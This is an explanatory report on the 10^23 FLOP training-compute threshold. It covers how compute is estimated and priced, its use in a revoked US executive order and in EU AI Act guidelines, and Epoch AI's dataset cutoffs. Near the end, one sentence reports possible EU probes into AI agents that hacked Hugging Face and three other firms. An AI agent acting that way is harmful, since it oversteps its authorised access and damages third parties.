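# The 10^23 FLOP threshold as a category for large-scale AI models: its legal origins, its use in datasets and its limits

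## What training compute is and how much 10^23 FLOP amounts to

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The totals are so large, and differ so much between models, that people tend to sort models by powers of ten. US and EU rules have used 10^23 FLOP (a one followed by 23 zeros) as a threshold, and some datasets class a model as "large-scale" if its training took more.

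Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, publishes the best-known of these datasets. It records the training compute, size, data and hardware of AI models, with estimates where developers have not disclosed the figures.

*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) presented Epoch AI's first collection of models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, 81 in all. It gave two reasons for tracking them: training compute drives what models can do, and the US and the EU had begun to attach reporting requirements to it. Those are good reasons to sort models by compute, but they don't explain why a dataset should take its cutoff from a regulation, where it determines who has obligations to a regulator. They also don't establish what readers can infer about a model in the dataset from its being above the cutoff. The answers depend on what counts as training compute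 and how much computation 10^23 FLOP is.

### Parameters, tokens and operations

An AI model consists mainly of a large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a particular structure. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe training as a repeated process in which the model processes a large amount of data and its parameters adapt. For a language model, the data is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, then the computer measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Training repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

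Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. All of these stages use FLOP, but people disagree about which to count in a model's total.

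FLOP, a quantity of work, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), a speed. Heim and Koessler illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Running constantly at that speed, one A100 would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week and take about ten years to reach 10^23.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, uses "flops" for the total amount of work, while hardware makers often use the same word for speed, which adds to the confusion between the two. The paper also gives its totals in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work that a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s does in a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so 10^23 FLOP is about 1,160 petaflop/s-days.

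A second source of error matters more near the threshold. Some sources count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the part of the database's documentation that covers such conversions, counts the pair as two FLOP, which matches how chip makers usually report speed. So a developer who reports 6 × 10^22 "multiply-adds" has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and a reader who misses the difference in units will wrongly place the model below the threshold.

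### Where the factor of 6 comes from

For most language models nobody needs to watch the chips to get a decent figure. A short formula does the job:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are counted each time the model processes them in training, so a text that it reads twice counts twice. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the derivation for the transformer, the design behind most current language models. It starts with the forward pass, the calculation that turns a token into a prediction. For each token, the computer does one multiplication per parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which makes 2 operations per parameter.

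The other 4 come from the backward pass, in which the computer works out how to correct the model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* splits this pass into two calculations, one for how the error depends on each parameter and one for how it depends on the intermediate values inside the model. The computer needs the second to carry the correction back to earlier layers. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, 2 per parameter per token, which brings the whole step to 6. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with scale, still uses this figure in its compute estimates for language models.

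The formula omits part of the cost of attention, the mechanism transformers use to relate each token to others in the same passage. This part grows with the length of the passage, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* drops it because it was small in the models under study. Its relative size depends on the ratio of the passage length to twelve times the model's width (the number of values the model uses to represent each token). For a model 4,096 values wide, including it would add about 4 percent to the total with passages of 2,048 tokens, but about two thirds with passages of 32,768 tokens, which could put a model just below the threshold over it. Most models of GPT-3's generation trained on short passages, and OpenAI's GPT-3 paper puts attention at typically under 10 percent of the compute of the models it compares.

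The formula also assumes that every parameter takes part in processing every token. Models that work this way are called "dense". *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) justifies applying the formula to a set of models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on the ground that they are dense. Many other models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, and for these Epoch AI counts only the active ones. Google's older T5 models also use only half of their parameters on any given token, so OpenAI's paper multiplies by 3 instead of 6. The largest T5, with 11 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, comes to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP by that count and twice as much by the plain formula. Both figures are below the 10^23 threshold, but a model three times the size trained on the same number of tokens would be just below it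 by the first count and above it by the second.

Reinforcement learning needs a different formula, because the model has to write the text it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts one forward pass to write the answer, another to check it against a reference model, and the usual 6 operations for learning. If the two models are the same size, the total is 10 operations per parameter for each token of the answer.

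OpenAI trained the largest version of GPT-3, which has 174.6 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The basic formula gives 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion = 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP (or 3.15 × 10^23 with the parameter count rounded to the usual 175 billion), about three times the threshold. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions on the same number of tokens. The largest of these, with 13 billion parameters, took 2.31 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a quarter of the threshold.

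### The size of 10^23 FLOP

Run backwards, the formula shows what sort of model 10^23 FLOP can buy. Dividing by 6 leaves about 1.67 × 10^22 to split between parameters and tokens, and a developer can split it in very different ways:

| Parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^23 FLOP | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 16.7 trillion | 16,700 |
| 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | 340 |
| 70 billion | 240 billion | 3.4 |

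A model can therefore exceed 10^23 FLOP without having many parameters. A model with one billion parameters would have to train on more than 50 times as much text as GPT-3 did. The middle row is more typical, because training sets of about that size were already common by early 2024. Rahman and colleagues noted that every downloadable Chinese model in their collection had trained on trillions of tokens. A 70-billion-parameter model exceeds the threshold with less text than GPT-3 was trained on.

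Another way to measure 10^23 FLOP is by how long chips take to perform it. Nvidia's H100, which Epoch AI treats as the most typical chip for training notable models in recent years, has a top speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. Real training runs are slower because chips spend time waiting for memory and for data from other chips. According to Epoch AI, large runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent of the top speed, a share called utilisation. At 40 percent, one H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and takes roughly 70,000 hours, or eight years, to reach 10^23 FLOP. A server with eight H100s would take one year, and a cluster of a thousand would take three days.

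What this costs depends on which rental price one believes. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 per chip-hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The two figures come from different samples (the second from 36 price listings), so the gap between them is not a discount that a buyer could count on. They still give a usable range:

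| Utilisation | H100 hours for 10^23 FLOP | Cost at $2.74 an hour | Cost at $3.53 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93,600 | $257,000 | $330,000 |
| 40% | 70,200 | $192,000 | $248,000 |
| 50% | 56,200 | $154,000 | $198,000 |

Renting the chips for a 10^23 FLOP training run costs very roughly $200,000. A longer commitment can lower the price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put one-year H100 contracts at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 in October 2025. At the March price, eight chips for a year would cost about $165,000. These sums cover only the chips for one successful run. Salaries, data, failed attempts and smaller preliminary experiments are extra, and for many developers they presumably cost more than the run itself.

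When Rahman and colleagues launched their collection, they put the cost of 10^23 FLOP at "hundreds of thousands of dollars or more", using cloud prices from December 2023. The cost has since fallen, but it is still of that order of magnitude. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the average H100 rental price falling from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. At 40 percent utilisation, that reduces the cost of 10^23 FLOP from about $465,000 to about $197,000.

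The first models to pass 10^23 FLOP were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs that the AI company DeepMind published in 2017. According to Rahman and colleagues, these programs used more than ten times the compute of any earlier model. No other model reached that scale until 2020. A small company or a well-funded university group can now afford to train a model with that much compute.

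### Why regulators and researchers watch compute

Interest in compute rests largely on scaling laws. Within a family of models that share a design and a training method and differ mainly in scale, the error in predicting text falls predictably as training compute rises. A developer can therefore train a few small models, fit a curve to the results and forecast how a much larger one will do before paying for it. OpenAI used scaling laws to guide its decisions about model size and data for GPT-3. Developers can also forecast results on practical tests. Epoch AI gives the examples of GPT-4's coding performance and the scores of Meta's Llama 3 models on a set of school science questions. Compute appeals to regulators because it gives them some information about a model before the model exists. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate compute before training starts and that outsiders,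 such as the firms that rent out the chips, can check it. The link between compute and performance is looser across families, because a better method or better data can make up for less compute. Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and would use a compute threshold only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

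## Which legal texts use 10^23 FLOP, and for what

Two legal texts have used 10^23 FLOP as a threshold. US President Joe Biden signed the first, Executive Order 14110, in October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The second is a set of guidelines on the EU AI Act that the European Commission published in July 2025. Neither text is a statute. The order directed federal agencies, and the guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act, which doesn't contain the figure. The two texts apply the threshold to different kinds of model, with almost no overlap.

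### The US order and its lower figure for biology

Section 4.2 of Biden's order, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), dealt with "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and applicable in a wide range of contexts, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing such models or showed an intention to. A company had to report its training activities and how it secured them, who held the model's weights (the trained values of its parameters) and how it protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. The order did not require companies to get a licence or cap the compute they could use.

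A developer can't know before training whether a model will be good at dangerous tasks, so the definition alone could not determine who had to report. The order required the Secretary to set technical conditions for reporting. Until the Secretary did so, under section 4.2(b) the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if its data was primarily biological sequences. Both thresholds counted integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not stay under them by training in integer arithmetic.

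Biological sequences are strings of letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA, RNA or proteins. A model can learn from them much as a language model learns from text, by predicting missing or upcoming letters. Researchers then use the model to predict what a protein does or to design a new one.

The same section required reports on computing clusters with machines in one data centre, a fast network between them and a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100 chips. At 40 percent utilisation, such a cluster would take about a month to perform 10^26 operations and about 42 minutes to perform 10^23.

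Section 4.2 does not explain the thousandfold difference. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, took the order's biosecurity provisions as evidence that the White House considered biological risk a major concern, and noted that the lower figure would put biological models under more oversight than general-purpose ones. CSET worried that someone could use tools that engineer or simulate biological molecules to design a new pathogen or toxin. They could also use such tools to alter a dangerous DNA sequence just enough that it no longer matches the lists suppliers use to screen orders.

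Model size was probably another reason for the lower threshold. Biological models are far smaller than the leading language models, and a single threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered none of them. The largest when Biden signed the order was probably xTrimoPGLM, a protein model from the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University, with 100 billion parameters and about a trillion training tokens. By the formula from the previous section, its training took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the lower threshold and less than a hundredth of the higher one. A US reporting duty could hardly have applied to a Chinese developer, but ESM3, from the US start-up EvolutionaryScale, also fell between the two thresholds. It came out in June 2024, while the order was in effect, and its developers report that training the largest version took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP.

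Few other models are likely to have met the test. Meta's earlier protein model ESM-2, with 15 billion parameters, fell short of it. The word "primarily" also excluded general language models trained on some genetic data, however large they were. Neither threshold required developers to report a language model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure.

The Commerce Department proposed permanent reporting rules in September 2024 but never completed them. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the interim thresholds. A month later the Arc Institute, a US research organisation, released Evo 2, a DNA model whose largest version took roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about twenty times the former 10^23 FLOP threshold.

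### The dataset came between the two texts

Rahman and colleagues published their collection of models above 10^23 FLOP in April 2024, when the only rule using that figure was the US rule for biological models. The European Parliament had approved the AI Act a month earlier, but the Act sets its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The EU did not use 10^23 as a general threshold until July 2025.

Epoch AI took the number from a rule about biology and applied it to language models, image generators and game-playing programs alike. The EU criterion came later, but it can look like the source because it now fits most of the models in the collection. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a news report on the EU guidelines, used Epoch AI's figures to show how many models the guidelines might affect, with at least 201 above the threshold and another 126 possibly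 above it. That count is only a rough guide because it is based on compute alone, while the EU criterion also depends on what a model produces.

For almost six months, from Trump's revocation to the Commission's publication, neither the US nor the EU had a legal text in effect that used 10^23 FLOP.

### How the Commission turned a definition into a number

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, and it contains no number. The European Commission acknowledges in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose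 AI models* (2025) that the definition gives developers no specific criteria for assessing their own models, and that the many companies affected need conditions that are simple to check.

The Commission turned to recital 98 of the Act because it judged that general-purpose models vary too much in their capabilities and uses for a precise list of capabilities to be feasible. Such a list would have followed the definition more closely. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law; they guide interpretation but create no duties. According to recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale", should count as general and widely competent. Self-supervision means that the training signal comes from the data itself, as when training compares a language model's prediction with the actual next word.

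The recital specifies a model size but not an amount of data. Training compute depends on both, so the Commission could set a single threshold for the two. It chose 10^23 FLOP, which is roughly what developers typically use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data.

The guidelines' indicative criterion for a general-purpose model is that it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language (as text or audio), or images or video from a text prompt. Text includes code, and audio includes speech. The Commission treats language as central because a model that generates it can communicate, store knowledge and reason, a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output brings. It describes image and video generators as typically narrower, but includes those that work from text prompts because they are flexible enough for many different tasks.

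The criterion matches the recital only loosely. Training a model with one billion parameters on three trillion tokens, ten times as many as GPT-3 was trained on, uses 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Most people would call three trillion tokens a large amount of data, so the model seems to match recital 98, yet it is well below the Commission's threshold. A model of this size needs 16.7 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. The Commission answers that developers were typically using 10^23 FLOP by mid-2025, and supports this with sample models in an annex to the guidelines. In the same text, it concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and leaves open the possibility of using benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do) in future.

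### Why the figure rose from 10^22

The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, in a working paper that was open to public consultation from 22 April to 22 May 2025. It raised the threshold to 10^23 in the final guidelines, published less than two months after the consultation closed. According to a footnote, the sample of models behind the draft had included several that used less than 10^23 FLOP, but academic groups and research non-profits had trained these purely for research. The Commission decided that they were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

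That is a fair reason for changing the sample, but it does less to show whether commercial models between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP are general. Such models have existed for years. Two company-built models, the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and Google's largest T5, fall between the draft and final thresholds. Raising the threshold is easier to defend for its practical effect. At the rental prices in the previous section, 10^22 FLOP costs about $20,000 in chip time, so under the draft, a student project that later released its model commercially could have faced EU paperwork.

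Two law firms disagree about what else changed. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* lists the test of what a model can generate as new in the final version. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two documents, says the working paper already paired its compute figure with the ability to generate text or images, and the final version extended that test to speech and video.

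### Exceptions above and below the line

Evidence about a particular model overrides the criterion. In exceptional cases, a model meets the criterion but is not a general-purpose model because it cannot competently perform a wide range of tasks, or fails the criterion but is a general-purpose model because it can. In its FAQ on the guidelines, the European Commission calls the criterion "not an absolute rule".

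The guidelines' worked examples show that one way a model can exceed 10^23 FLOP and still not count as general-purpose is by being narrow. A model trained only to transcribe speech, using 10^24 FLOP, meets both parts of the criterion because it generates text and exceeds the compute threshold tenfold. But it is not a general-purpose model if transcription is all it does competently. The Commission applies the same reasoning to models that read text aloud, generate sound effects or set lyrics to music.

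A chess or weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP passes the compute test but doesn't meet the criterion, because it generates neither language nor images or video from text. No exception is therefore needed to exclude it, and its narrowness confirms the result. The same reasoning would exclude AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

The Commission says that models for sharpening images or filling in damaged parts of them meet the criterion because they "can generate images". But the only image generation the criterion mentions is text-to-image, and a model that sharpens a blurred picture may not take any text as input. Such a model is too narrow to count either way, but anyone classifying an image model should check whether it takes a text prompt before deciding that it meets the criterion.

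The guidelines give no example of the opposite exception, a general model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. Their only sample model below the threshold is a language model trained with 10^22 FLOP that cannot do a wide range of tasks, and the Commission places it outside the category. Exceptions below the threshold may come to matter more because, as methods and data improve, a small model released in 2026 may well do more than a model that was just over the threshold in 2020.

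The output test also distinguishes the EU's use of 10^23 from the American one. A protein model such as xTrimoPGLM exceeded the US figure but does not meet the EU criterion, because protein sequences are not language in the Commission's sense. A chatbot trained with 10^24 FLOP meets the EU criterion but was far below the US threshold for general models.

### Duties and legal force

The provider of a general-purpose model has duties under the Act. The provider is the company or other body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.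 Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters and the relevant information public and no charge for using it, are exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

These duties come from the Act, and they apply because a model meets the definition in Article 3(63). Exceeding 10^23 FLOP and being able to generate language are only evidence that it does. *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, an announcement carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles, presents these two criteria as the definition and leaves out the exceptions.

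The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission is the sole enforcer of these duties and has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is too narrow for the duties to apply, but will probably have to explain why. A model below the threshold is less likely to be covered, but could still be.

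The Act itself sets a much firmer threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model trained with more than this cumulative amount of compute is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and this makes it a systemic-risk model. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model should not be classified this way, but it must provide the evidence, and the extra duties continue while the Commission considers the case. To change the 10^25 threshold, the Commission must adopt a delegated act, a formal legal measure that the AI Act empowers it to adopt, whereas it can change the 10^23 threshold by revising its guidelines.

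The main threshold now in force in the United States comes from SB 53, a California statute that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the higher of the two figures in Biden's executive order.

| Training compute | Source | Status in December 2026 | What exceeding it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23, mainly biological sequence data | Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports to the US government on training, security and red-team tests |
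| 10^23, with language, text-to-image or text-to-video output | Commission guidelines | In use, not binding | Indication that the model is general-purpose: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content |
| 10^25, cumulative | EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | In force | Presumption of systemic risk: notification, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| 10^26, any data | Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | The same reports as for biological models above 10^23 |
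| 10^26, including later fine-tuning | California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Public transparency reports and reports of critical safety incidents; developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework |

If chip rental alone costs about $200,000 for 10^23 FLOP, then it costs about $20 million for 10^25 and about $200 million for 10^26. The 10^23 threshold therefore affects far more developers than the other two, including ones with much smaller budgets.

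### The position in December 2026

The Commission does not appear to have changed the 10^23 figure since July 2025. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update of 30 July 2026 from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives it as the current threshold. Two dates in the update might suggest a new edition of the guidelines, but the Commission's download page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) supports neither and gives 18 July 2025. One of the update's dates is 18 July 2026, most likely a slip in the year, and the other is April 2026. The EU did amend the AI Act itself in July 2026, through the Digital Omnibus on AI. This regulation mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, to December 2027 and August 2028. Mayer Brown reports no change to the definition of a general-purpose model.

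Providers have had duties since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not penalise anyone for ignoring them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A small company with a model just over 10^23 FLOP could therefore in principle face a fine many times what it paid to train the model.

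The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has preferred to start with informal contact. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes technical discussions with companies, with formal powers used if those fail. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reads the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* as a sign that the office expects companies to have already checked their models against the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions.

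Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline covers every model in the count of 201 that was already on sale in the EU, so the duties are not yet enforceable for a large share of the models above 10^23 FLOP.

The publicly known disputes involve the most advanced developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), formal investigations could open as early as December over AI agents that hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face and three other firms. These cases concern how companies manage risk and will not settle how the rules apply to a model near 10^23 FLOP.

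In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, told EU leaders that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about compute. Verification would be even harder at 10^23 FLOP, where there are many more developers and a training run can fit on a few rented servers.

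The US Congress has several bills on frontier AI before it but has passed none. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one of them, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California, and has no lower threshold for biological models.

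## Choosing a cutoff for a dataset: fixed, moving or not based on compute

A regulator sets a threshold to decide who has duties, while someone building a dataset has to decide which models are worth the time it takes to find them and estimate their compute, and which make sense to count together. The dataset builder can borrow a fixed number from a legal text, move the cutoff as the largest models change, or select models by something other than compute. Epoch AI uses all three methods in one database.

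### Epoch AI's reasons and its labels

Epoch AI has given two reasons for using 10^23 FLOP. US and EU rules base reporting requirements on compute, and *Large-Scale AI Models* (Epoch AI, 2024) describes the figure as "roughly the compute scale of GPT-3 and above". Neither is a strong reason to choose 10^23 in particular. The same page compares its models with regulatory thresholds of 10^25 for the EU and 10^26 for the US, but leaves out the only rule that used 10^23 at the time, the US rule for biological models. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so that figure would have matched it better. Epoch AI probably mainly wanted a round number near a famous model, which is a sensible enough way to decide where to stop searching.

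The database now has three labels. "Large-scale" models are those above 10^23 FLOP, which Epoch AI describes as a static threshold. "Frontier" models ranked in the top 5 by training compute when they came out. "Notable" models meet at least one of several criteria, which Epoch AI sets out in its documentation:

- more than 5,000 citations
- more than a million monthly users
- state-of-the-art performance
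- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1 percent of the costliest model's so far if that is more
- comparable historical significance, or a judgement by Epoch AI's staff that the model is at least as notable as the others

Epoch AI's latest field list covers 3,731 models, of which 521 are or may be above 10^23 FLOP, 138 have the frontier label and 1,128 meet a notability criterion. A model can be in all three groups.

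Epoch AI has changed what it labels a frontier model. In September 2025, its *Data on AI Models* defined the label as the top 10, and it still used that definition in mid-2026, when the database held just over 3,500 models. Epoch AI has since narrowed the label to the top 5, without giving a reason in its changelog. A model that ranked eighth at its release has therefore lost the label. Two analyses of Epoch AI's "frontier models" from different months may cover quite different sets.

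Epoch AI compares each model with its contemporaries and doesn't withdraw the label when larger models appear. A decades-old model can therefore have the label even if it used trivial compute by today's standards. Readers who want a list of today's largest models need a different filter.

Deciding whether a model is notable takes the most judgement. A model counts as state of the art if it was probably the best in existence at a task "of genuine interest". The usual evidence is a result on a recognised benchmark. A benchmark is recognised if it has 100 citations, has ten submissions from at least three research groups, or was published in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Staff can accept other evidence, as they did for the weather model GraphCast. The rules are reasonable, but two careful people could apply them to the same model and disagree. Even the citation criterion is uncertain, because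 Epoch AI's summary page still gives it as 1,000.

### What a legal threshold gives a dataset

A dataset that shares its cutoff with a rule can help answer questions about the rule. The Stack used Epoch AI's figures for this when the EU guidelines came out. Counting only notable models would have given a much lower figure. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), at least 324 models were likely to be above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, and only 156 of them were notable.

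A compute cutoff is also easier for others to apply. Anyone with a model's parameter and token counts can recalculate its training compute and check the label, and Epoch AI doesn't have to decide whether the model is important. A model can pass 10^23 FLOP before its release, whereas 5,000 citations usually take years to accumulate, so selecting by citations disadvantages recent work. Many developers disclose too little to calculate compute directly, so someone still has to use judgement to estimate it. People who disagree about an estimate can at least compare their inputs.

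Another argument for a fixed cutoff, unrelated to law, is that it holds the amount of computation constant, so counts for 2020 and 2025 measure the same thing. This suits studies of how widely the ability to train models of a given size has spread.

The dataset and the law share a threshold of 10^23 FLOP but apply it differently. The EU also has an output test, which the dataset doesn't apply, and the Commission's compute figure includes work that Epoch AI's total of pretraining and fine-tuning may omit. Legal thresholds also change for reasons unrelated to data collection. If the Commission revises its figure, Epoch AI will have to either follow it and break its time series, or keep 10^23 and lose the link to the law, which was one of the reasons for choosing that cutoff.

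### How a fixed threshold ages

For a few years, so few models exceeded 10^23 FLOP that the threshold identified the leading ones, although neither legal text used it for that purpose.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. At that rate, the compute of the largest models grows tenfold relative to any fixed threshold about every 19 months. DeepMind's Go programs passed the 10^23 FLOP threshold about eight years before xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025. Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times the threshold.

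When Rahman and colleagues launched the collection in 2024, they warned that thresholds for monitoring models might have to rise to keep the focus on the cutting edge. Epoch AI has left the large-scale threshold unchanged and uses the frontier label to track the most advanced models.

Algorithmic progress could be a reason to lower the threshold instead. Developers can reach a given level of performance with less compute each year, so a fixed threshold also misses more and more models as capable as those it once caught. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that year.

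A compiler has to raise the threshold over time to keep following the largest models, but lower it to keep following models above a certain level of ability. A fixed threshold keeps only the amount of computation constant. The criticism that 10^23 FLOP is out of date is therefore incomplete unless the critic says what the dataset is for.

### Fixed and relative thresholds compared

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed different compute thresholds. They project the total compute developers will use for training, divide it among models of different sizes according to past patterns, and count the models above each threshold. They expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90 percent intervals). They also expect the number of models added each year to increase.

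The forecast for 10^25 FLOP can be partly checked against Epoch AI's count. Epoch had identified 33 models above that threshold by about the middle of 2025, and roughly two a month had appeared during 2024. Reaching 103 by the end of 2028, the bottom of the forecast range, would take about 20 new models a year. That is slightly fewer than in 2024, so the bottom of the range looks cautious. Reaching 306, the top, would take about 78 a year.

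Epoch AI's forecast, published a month after Kumar and Manning's, has a median of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its conservative and aggressive scenarios for 2030 give 61 and 528. Both forecasts predict rapid growth, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they didn't both use Epoch AI's data on notable models. That data leaves out many smaller models, so the forecasts are least complete for thresholds far below the frontier. For 10^23 FLOP, Epoch AI warns that the full number of published models could easily be four times its projection.

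Kumar and Manning also tested thresholds that move with the largest model so far. They measured the distance in orders of magnitude, where one order is a factor of ten:

| Position of the threshold | Share of the largest model's compute | New models caught per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 orders of magnitude below the largest model | About a third | About 7 |
| 1 order of magnitude below | A tenth | About 15 |
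| 1.5 orders of magnitude below | About a thirtieth | 21 to 22 |

These numbers stay nearly flat through 2028, so a relative threshold is attractive to anyone with limited staff, whether they evaluate models for a regulator or write database entries. Someone who can thoroughly research 15 models a year can choose a rule that about that many will meet.

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives similar advice from a regulator's perspective. It recommends using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, partly because a regulator can evaluate only so many. It would raise the EU's threshold for systemic risk from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and review it twice a year. The number of models above a fixed threshold is hard to predict. For the year from August 2025,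 the study's estimates of the number above 10^25 FLOP ranged from 25 to 2,007.

Erben and colleagues are wary of tying the threshold automatically to the largest model, because developers couldn't plan around a moving threshold, leading companies might time or shape their disclosures to shift it, and it wouldn't account for gains in efficiency. The planning problem barely matters for a dataset, since nobody has to do anything when a label changes, but the efficiency problem remains.

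A dataset has the added problem that the largest model's developer often hasn't disclosed its compute. If a compiler overestimates that figure by a factor of three, a threshold set at a tenth of it will also be three times too high, and the dataset will omit models that should qualify. A top-5 or top-20 rule is less sensitive to this error, since the largest model ranks first either way. But it admits the same number of models whether the next one down is almost as large or a hundred times smaller. I expect most analysts to care more about the undisclosed compute, given how little the leading developers now publish.

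### Criteria other than compute

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written for the state government, suggests three practical tests for any threshold: how early the quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. The report applies these tests to regulation. For a dataset, outside verification matters most, because its compilers can't demand documents from anyone.

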